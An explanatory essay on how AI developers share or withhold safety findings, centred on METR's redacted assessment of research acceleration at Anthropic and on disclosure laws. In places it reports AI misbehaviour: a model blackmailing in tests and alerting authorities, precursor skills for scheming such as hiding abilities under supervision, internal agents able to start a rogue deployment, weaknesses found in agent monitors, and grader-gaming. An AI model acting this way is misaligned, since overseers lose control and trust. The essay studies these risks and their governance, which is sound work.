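Some AI safety researchers complain that frontier developers hold back safety work that their competitors need. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. When companies don't share this work, their teams may spend months repeating one another's experiments, and one company may train a more powerful model without a safety method that a rival already has.

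Much of this secrecy may have ordinary causes. Writing a paper takes time, and many results are too small to justify it. Anthropic researchers who were asked about this said they were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

Commercial motives probably matter too. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't misuse their computers or make up facts, so a company can profit by keeping its method for training one secret. Makers of self-driving cars have likewise been reluctant to share crash data because they regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But customers have little reason to pay one supplier more for reducing a danger to all of humanity, so a method that addresses only that danger has less commercial value and is easier to share.

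Bad publicity can also discourage openness. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had used blackmail in tests and had sometimes tried to alert the authorities about users' wrongdoing. Many news stories then condemned the model, while competitors that published less about their own models drew less criticism.

Defenders of the companies reply that much of the companies' safety research concerns scalable oversight, which is so useful for building models that nobody should expect them to publish it by default. The objection is serious but applies much less to failed experiments, tests for deception or descriptions of what a model did wrong. It also doesn't explain why DeepMind would hold back a study just because Google's model did badly in it. For methods that do help build models, some critics suggest a trusted intermediary could decide which details are safe to share.

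### Who reviews a publication

Developers reveal little about who approves their papers. DeepMind reportedly requires several approvals, but it hasn't said publicly who gives them or what standards they use. A former policy researcher at OpenAI described a growing number of steps before publication and said it was much harder to publish a paper about a problem without a solution. A preference for papers with solutions would delay warnings in particular, because people usually discover a danger before they know how to fix it.

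MIRI was more open about one part of its procedure. Ideas from its closed retreats could be shared outside them only after a slow bureaucratic process and with every participant's active support, which gave each participant a veto.

The timing of a review also matters. If reviewers first see a finished paper, the researchers have already spent months on it, and colleagues may have spread the main idea in conversation. A review at the start of a project avoids this, but the reviewers can't know what the research will find. A developer could do a quick check at the start to limit who sees the work, then a full review once the results are in.

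Smaller organisations can draw on an existing process instead of inventing their own. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, began a project on responsible publication in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the software company Salesforce had used a process based on this project when deciding to publish its language model CTRL.

Public accounts of review at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe how an author can appeal a refusal. Google says staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels, but a researcher who disagrees with a decision may not be free to criticise it in public. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported in November 2026 that some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred staff from ever criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher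 who had resigned in October, said he had formally challenged the clause in September and nothing had changed.

Google has since removed the lifelong part of the ban for new employees, and an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Existing contracts have not changed. British law overrides any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a warning about a crime or a danger to health and safety. A researcher with evidence of a serious danger might therefore have legal protection, but publishing a paper that shows a company's model performing worse than a competitor's would probably not be protected.

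## What Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its pace of progress

Developers also edit what outsiders write about them, if those outsiders have seen confidential data. In 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted from METR's report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published the redacted version on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It gives METR's conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

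### What METR could see and say

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it down.

Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR received, but Zvi quotes a summary. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks. It saw how efficiently Anthropic used computing power and data over time, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how much the company spent on running AI agents. It also received staff surveys, counts of the code employees contributed, and information about which staff produced which advances. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of subjects, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic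 considered information too sensitive even for METR.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably improved the study a great deal, but it also left METR partly dependent on Anthropic's employees to interpret Anthropic's data.

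METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms given in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the public version, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

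METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that this table, or explanations elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

These terms prevent a developer from secretly weakening a report, but METR could not overrule a redaction. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers control the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them. Payment can create a conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator may still have to accept limits on what it reports. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for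 its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. It adds that one restriction can make another less necessary. For example, a company that stops evaluators from taking copies away may be able to show them more on its own premises. The right to redact might work the same way, because Anthropic would probably have shown METR much less without control over what METR published. Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

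### What METR found

METR's main public measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

The result depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

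METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. This range makes a large difference to anyone preparing for a new capability. A capability that would have taken 24 months at the earlier pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice and 8 months at three times.

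The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR was less sure about messier work. It might also have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, since any later period would look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated how much the models' real-world effects were growing.

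METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80%, but it was very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers, but METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

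Employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

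METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The report changed some people's minds even without the redacted evidence. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, because improvements usually become harder to find and progress had depended heavily on additional compute. Zvi wrote that many people now expected advanced AI sooner. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the report and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

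### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's *Updates* show that it published a review on the same day of what Anthropic's August risk report had said about automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic had said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

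METR read the public report, a private version and other unpublished data. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The two documents measure acceleration differently, so the gap between their figures is smaller than it looks. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's headline figure compares it with Anthropic's past pace. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would have been moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would then have sped up its progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is still less than two. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August report covered events only up to July 15.

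According to Constantin, Anthropic had tried to check its draft by giving a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model noted its own conflict of interest and judged the draft candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record". Anthropic published the criticism. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared.

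The February edition left out evidence that METR received in a separate document, including results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Omissions like this can make a public report understate a danger, and readers won't notice them by counting redactions.

### Why the causes of the acceleration help overseers and rivals

A developer can often warn people about a capability without explaining how it built the model. This is much harder with research acceleration, because whether the acceleration will continue depends on its causes. The kinds of data METR saw could help both an overseer and a rival.

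| Evidence | What an overseer could learn | What a rival could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning | Whether improvements are becoming harder to find | Which stage of training deserves more money |
| Spending on AI agents | How much research the company is handing to AI | How much to spend on its own agents |
| Which staff produced which advances | Whether progress still depends on a few people's ideas | Whom to recruit |
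| Analysis of bottlenecks | Whether the acceleration is likely to continue | Which obstacle to remove first |

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer's agents can test small changes to a model ten times as fast as people can, but the developer still has to confirm each promising change in a large training run. An official who knows these details can see that progress will soon stall unless the developer gets more chips. A rival who knows them can copy the arrangement by giving small experiments to agents and reserving its chips for the large runs. If the developer removes the details of the experiments, the rival can no longer use them to copy the arrangement, but the official also has no reason to expect a slowdown.

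Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so officials know that METR saw no clear obstacle but can't check whether it examined the right possible bottlenecks. Being unable to check matters more than usual because METR had changed its mind several times.

Rivals still learned from the public version that a leading developer had roughly doubled its pace of progress without faster growth in training compute, and that using AI in research was probably the main reason. A company that had doubted whether agents were worth the expense now has evidence that they are.

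### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the executive who oversees its policy on severe risks. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he gave both commercial and safety reasons. He argued that giving rivals a roadmap would increase the risks that worried METR.

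McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still considering the arguments on both sides. He promised that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of its pace of progress.

His safety argument is plausible. METR worries that models could suddenly acquire extreme and risky abilities if AI speeds up AI development. Several developers working at twice the old pace would be more dangerous than one. How much the full text would add to that danger depends on what rivals already know.

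The argument also assumes that acceleration at Anthropic is less dangerous than acceleration elsewhere. Anthropic can point out that it invited METR in and has called for limits on the whole industry. A sceptic can answer that METR found the company's pace had roughly doubled while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. People who trust Anthropic to use a lead well will find the redactions easier to accept than people who think any company in the lead adds to the danger.

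METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it into a single picture. The public can't examine this evidence, compare it with other sources or reach its own conclusions, so it has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal for such important questions.

This would be a problem even if everyone trusted METR completely. An honest evaluator can misread ambiguous data, and some of METR's staff disagreed with one another. A specialist on computing power or an economist who studies research productivity might notice something METR's small team missed, but only if they could see the data.

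Zvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wanted Congress to see the full report. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that lawmakers subpoena the company for what it knows. They could then compare METR's conclusions with the evidence. Whether the public learned more would depend on what lawmakers released, and a leak could give rivals the roadmap that McCandlish wanted to withhold.

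### Four criteria for judging a redaction

METR had already developed criteria for judging Anthropic's redactions. It used them in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which it finished in March. That report was Anthropic's own assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage important work. METR read the complete text and asked four things about the passages that Anthropic planned to remove:

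- Scope: what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
- Balance: did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in openness?
- Materiality: did any of the redactions matter to METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic removed five passages. METR thought that publishing any of them would have harmed the company without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little harm. The redacted material did not influence METR's conclusions much.

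METR wrote the November report itself, so the criteria need a small change to apply to it. Materiality then depends on whether the hidden evidence mattered to METR's own findings.

| Criterion | Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Acceleration report, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | Intellectual property for four passages, public safety for one | The information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance |
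| Balance | Publishing would cost Anthropic something and help the public little | Publishing could help the public check the findings, and could also speed up rivals |
| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions are missing |

The November redactions clearly do worse than the March ones on scope and materiality, but they don't necessarily fail the balance test. The balance was easy to judge in March because the public had little to gain from the missing passages. It is harder to judge in November because the hidden evidence may be much more useful to both the public and rivals. METR's statement on the November redactions quoted Anthropic's reason without endorsing or rejecting it.

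METR had been more comfortable with Anthropic's decisions in the past. In October 2025, it found the redactions to an earlier sabotage report "justified on balance". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes these redactions as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed from one generation to the next, and the status of some internal research. METR accepted that the information could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought publishing it would have added little to openness or safety, or might even have done harm.

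Two of the 2025 redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They concerned how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and how it differed from Claude Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on, but Anthropic kept the number private.

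Other METR reports had even less redacted. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong. They included details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and none affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

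In March 2026 Anthropic could veto METR's entire review of its Opus 4.6 report, because the two organisations were still testing the review process. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR only had to reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. By November METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, which made it better able to warn the public, but Anthropic redacted much more of the supporting evidence than it had in March.

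### How to tell a safety reason from a commercial one

The March review shows how little outsiders can learn from the label on a redaction. Anthropic had marked four passages as intellectual property and a fifth as a matter of public safety. METR, which had read the passages, found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic should have cited its own operational security, as well as public safety, for the fifth. Neither label was seriously misleading, but someone who saw only the published version could not have known that either needed correcting.

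The problem was harder in November because McCandlish's two reasons support many of the same redactions. But an evaluator who has read the full text can look for passages where the reasons conflict.

For example, what Anthropic earns from each customer might help a competitor set prices but would hardly help it train a better model, so removing that figure would be a commercial decision. But suppose much of the speed-up came from a way of organising Claude agents that any customer could copy. Publishing the method might greatly increase sales of Claude. If Anthropic removed it despite the lost revenue, that would be good evidence that the company feared speeding up others.

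An evaluator could sort the redactions in this way and publish the totals. It might report, for instance, that 40 passages would speed up rivals, 15 would only help them compete for customers and 5 seemed to do neither. Readers would learn which reason accounted for the most redactions without seeing any of the passages. The last group would deserve the most attention, since a company might remove such passages only because they were embarrassing. The evaluator would need the company's agreement to publish the totals before the work began.

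Outsiders can also compare a company's redactions with its behaviour elsewhere. A company that says a fact is too dangerous to publish because rivals might use it should be equally careful about telling investors, job candidates and business partners, who might pass it on. If it promotes the fact to investors, its safety reason becomes hard to believe. This comparison was especially relevant in November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, because a research lead that nobody could copy would have made those shares more attractive.

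Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence in its favour. On December 4 it accepted a competitive disadvantage by publishing its pretraining losses and a rough compute figure, so it is willing to give up some commercial secrecy when it thinks the public needs the information. But those figures describe the results of its research, and the passages it redacted from METR's report would have helped explain how it achieved them.

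## Sharing information with regulators, evaluators and rivals but not the public

METR saw far more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did. This is an example of tiered disclosure, in which a developer gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. The developer decides who receives the information, in how much detail, when, and under what confidentiality obligations, rather than only whether to publish it.

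Suppose tests show that a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The developer could send the full test records to a government biosecurity team the same day, under a legal duty of secrecy. A week later it could show outside evaluators the test design under a contract. It could tell companies that make DNA to order which kinds of request to watch for. When it releases the model, it could tell the public that the model crossed a danger threshold and list the added safeguards.

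The four choices affect one another. A developer that shares a finding early, before it has any safeguards, needs a stricter duty of confidence. If it wants to tell more people, it usually has to leave out more detail.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from a biological safety test by audience.

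| Audience | What developers would share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and the techniques that testers used to enhance the model |
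| Only people who need the information to act | Specific weaknesses in a model, biological training data and private datasets |

A full threat model describes, step by step, how someone could use AI to cause harm. Experts need it to judge whether a test measures the right skills, but an attacker could use it as a plan. If developers shared it only with experts, the public would still see one sample question from a private test, with details such as a virus's name removed.

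The tiers are meant to prevent attention hazards as well as information hazards. An attention hazard is the risk of pointing people towards something, even if they could already have found it. For example, a would-be attacker with access to thousands of papers on viruses may not know which ones matter. A report that a model was especially helpful with one technique would narrow the search without revealing anything new.

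Naming the model with the most dangerous knowledge and the weakest safeguards would have a similar effect, so the Forum advises against it. Its advice is less clear for models already on sale. It would generally name them so that outside security experts could help, but it would not reveal which model has a weakness that could seriously increase the danger.

Information can move between tiers. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish only the overall level of risk and restrict most of the rest. If the developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want it to publish more than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. The developer can share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. It can also leave out the sensitive part, for example by telling a trusted network that a model has a weakness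 without saying which model or how to exploit it.

Readers can draw conclusions from what a company withholds. If it usually publishes its methods and suddenly reports only a risk level, they can guess that the results were bad. This warns the public and also shows rivals that the capability is achievable.

The Forum recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this will do no harm. Its experts disagreed about whether to publish elicitation techniques, though many wanted to. As a compromise, a developer might publish how many hours it spent on elicitation, or a general principle such as giving the model tools.

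This system is much better suited to preventing misuse than to keeping rivals from speeding up. Other developers belong to the trusted networks, so they could receive the elicitation techniques that the Forum wants to keep from attackers. A developer worried mainly about the pace of progress would need a list of recipients that includes regulators and evaluators but excludes competitors.

### How a warning could reach the people who can act on it

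A power company that is allowed to see a finding still needs someone to send it. In June 2024, researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a process called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They adapted it from software security, where people who find a flaw give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish it. They define a dual-use capability as one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders.

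The process involves finders, a coordinator and defenders. In the researchers' main example, a developer is the finder. Partway through a training run, it discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical infrastructure. It reports this to the coordinator, ideally a government office that collects such reports and decides who needs them. The coordinator passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model.

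Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in the systems of several industries so that the operators can repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and tries to attack the same systems, with very little effect.

Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, but chose the defenders itself. A coordinator could reach organisations that a developer has never dealt with. For a biological danger, these might include health agencies and the companies that make DNA.

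The year of preparation may be optimistic, since OpenAI had a comparable hacking model within about five weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The process also fails if people don't report what they find. Companies may stay silent if they are told their secrets could leak from a government office, and testers may fear prosecution. For instance, if a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons, even checking its answer could be a crime. If the definitions of what to report are vague, companies that fear punishment for silence may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator with trivial findings.

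The researchers wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Warnings before a model reaches a danger threshold

A developer that reports a danger only once it has fully developed gives defenders little time to prepare. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, complained that companies often waited until a model's release or later to share what they knew. For example, OpenAI made GPT-4o available on May 14, 2024, but did not publish its system card until August 8.

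Pistillo and Stix, who worked at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, suggested breaking each dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, the simpler skills it requires. They compared this to burgling a vault, where a thief has to be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and has to pick locks before opening the vault. Watching for the earlier skills gives a warning long before the burglary.

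Pistillo and Stix applied the idea to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A model would first need to reason about itself and pursue goals. It would then need to understand that people oversee it and might stop it if they discovered its goals. Later it might hide its abilities in tests, and finally do so even under close supervision. They arranged these skills in zones of increasing danger and wanted developers to report each skill when it was first detected, before releasing the model.

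The reports would go to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. They have technical staff, don't compete with developers and mostly can't punish them, so developers have less reason to hide bad news. But an institute without enforcement powers also can't order a developer to act on the danger. The EU's AI Office has these powers. Pistillo and Stix suggested separating its staff who receive warnings from those who enforce the rules, or protecting companies that report. EU cartel law is a precedent for such protection, since the first company to provide enough evidence of a cartel can escape fines.

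Institutes would protect the information more strictly as a model approached the danger threshold, and might eventually classify it. They would also warn institutes in other countries. They could do this safely by sharing a tearline, the part of an intelligence report that partners can act on without learning the sources or methods behind it. For example, an institute might report that a model can now hide its abilities in tests, without naming the developer or describing the test.

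The scheme works best if skills appear one at a time in a predictable order, but a new model may gain several at once, especially when progress is fast. The earliest skills are too common to be useful as warnings, because any good assistant has to pursue goals. Reports about the later skills would be much more informative, but a rival who obtained them would get a list of milestones and learn that someone had reached them. Pistillo and Stix wanted such strict security partly because they recognised that leaks could set off a race.

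### What companies shared with METR in 2026

In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would assess the risk of losing control of AI across each participating company, instead of one model at a time. It planned to request information from the companies and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

In the first attempt, a pilot in February and March 2026, each of the four companies gave METR access, at METR's request, to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its AI was improving.

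METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished facts could be made public. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one that was very hard to stop. The public learned this without seeing most of the confidential evidence.

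The companies still had a good deal of control over the process, because any of them could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then dropped out. If the companies with the most worrying evidence are the most likely to leave, those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, so an official would not have learned from METR which company most needed better safeguards.

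METR said it made some of these choices because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. A reader commented beneath METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies should disclose in future.

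Some of what evaluators discover should stay private for a while. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic needed time to repair them before the details became public.

### What California's SB 53 lets developers withhold

Governments can require developers to share information that evaluators can only request. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

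These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the removed text for five years. The redaction clause does not require the developer to send that text to anyone, but keeping it preserves evidence that investigators could need later.

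Neither the law nor Anthropic's policy lists the risk of speeding up rivals as a separate ground for withholding information from the public, but a developer can usually call a training method that poses this risk a trade secret.

Other information goes only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law does not apply to these reports.

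An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internally used models public. Amendments dropped this public disclosure, according to a California Legislature analysis. The change matters more now that developers use powerful models internally long before releasing them, or without ever releasing them.

Martinez (2025) points out that the permission to redact covers only published documents. AI developers often license other companies' confidential information under contracts that forbid disclosure, so a duty to report may conflict with those contracts.

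### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for published frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

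As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows redactions on the same grounds as SB 53. It also requires developers to explain the redactions and keep the removed text for five years. But developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. The reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also has to agree to any alternative schedule for summaries about internal use.

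New York is already preparing to enforce the law. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration website is open and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the attorney general's office review the frameworks. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and requires independent audits of compliance.

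The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage systemic risks, and they can show that they do by following a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, so it must show compliance another way. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

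Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories share much more with the AI Office than with the public. They send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

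| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In use, voluntary |
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Duties after removing text | Explain the removal and keep the text for five years | The same | No matching duty to explain each removal to the public |
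| Mainly for officials | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Full reports on models and their risks |

California and New York give the public a better account of what is missing, while the EU code gives officials more of the evidence. An ideal rule would probably do both, giving officials the full report and everyone else an explanation of each omission.

The state laws also don't cover some important information. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, so they may not count as frontier models. Neither law specifically requires a developer to report how quickly AI is speeding up its research. METR learned this about Anthropic because the company let it investigate. The legal duty to justify redactions does not cover a report that METR published.

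### Leaks

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each one has a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with ten recipients and 64% with fifty. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep trusted networks small and to send each recipient only what it needs.

A coordinator creates a different danger because it holds secrets from many companies. A spy who breaks into a shared government office might learn every developer's weaknesses instead of just one developer's. Exemptions from public-records laws block lawful requests for this material but don't prevent theft. SB 53 reduces the damage a theft could do by asking for summaries of internal assessments instead of the full documents. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff who need the information see it.

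Governments may also use what they learn for their own purposes. A security agency that hears about a new hacking ability might want to use it to attack other countries, which would give the agency a reason to delay repairs that would protect the public. The proposal for coordinated disclosure partly guards against this by sending reports to agencies that defend particular industries, but the same agency may be responsible for both defense and attack.

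### Antitrust limits on sharing between rivals

Competition law makes it risky for developers to share some information with each other. In the United States and the EU, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. If they exchange confidential plans about prices, output or release dates, a court can treat the exchange as evidence of such an agreement, and sometimes as a violation in itself.

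The antitrust risk depends heavily on what companies share. If one company warns another that models are learning to cheat because of a faulty grader, each can fix its own training and keep competing. If the first company reveals that it will delay its next model until March, the other may decide that it can safely wait too. Developers need to discuss such plans to agree on a slower pace, so antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to agreeing to slow down than to sharing safety methods.

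An independent organisation can reduce the risk by collecting confidential figures and publishing only totals or averages. For many years, US authorities treated some exchanges of this kind in health care as safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old and at least five companies contributed. They withdrew that guidance in 2023.

Frontier AI would often have failed the test anyway because it has so few leading companies. METR's pilot covered four. If an evaluator published the average computing budget of only two companies, each could use its own figure to work out the other's. Old data would also be of little use for enforcing a limit on models that change every few months.

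A regulator could collect the figures and set the limit itself. This would avoid much of the legal problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement. It would also reduce the risk of speeding up rivals, since no company would need to see another's data.

Companies can use antitrust law as an excuse to keep a profitable safety method secret. The excuse is weak when they could publish the method, because giving everyone the same technical information usually carries less antitrust risk than sharing it privately with selected competitors.

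### What the public still cannot check

When a developer tells officials more than it tells the public, people have to trust both the developer and the officials. The public can't tell whether an agency understood a report, asked the right questions or ignored a warning.

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. Both reports will combine the incidents and omit the companies' names. If there are only three incidents in a year, the office may have to describe them so vaguely that readers learn almost nothing, because more detail could reveal which companies were involved.

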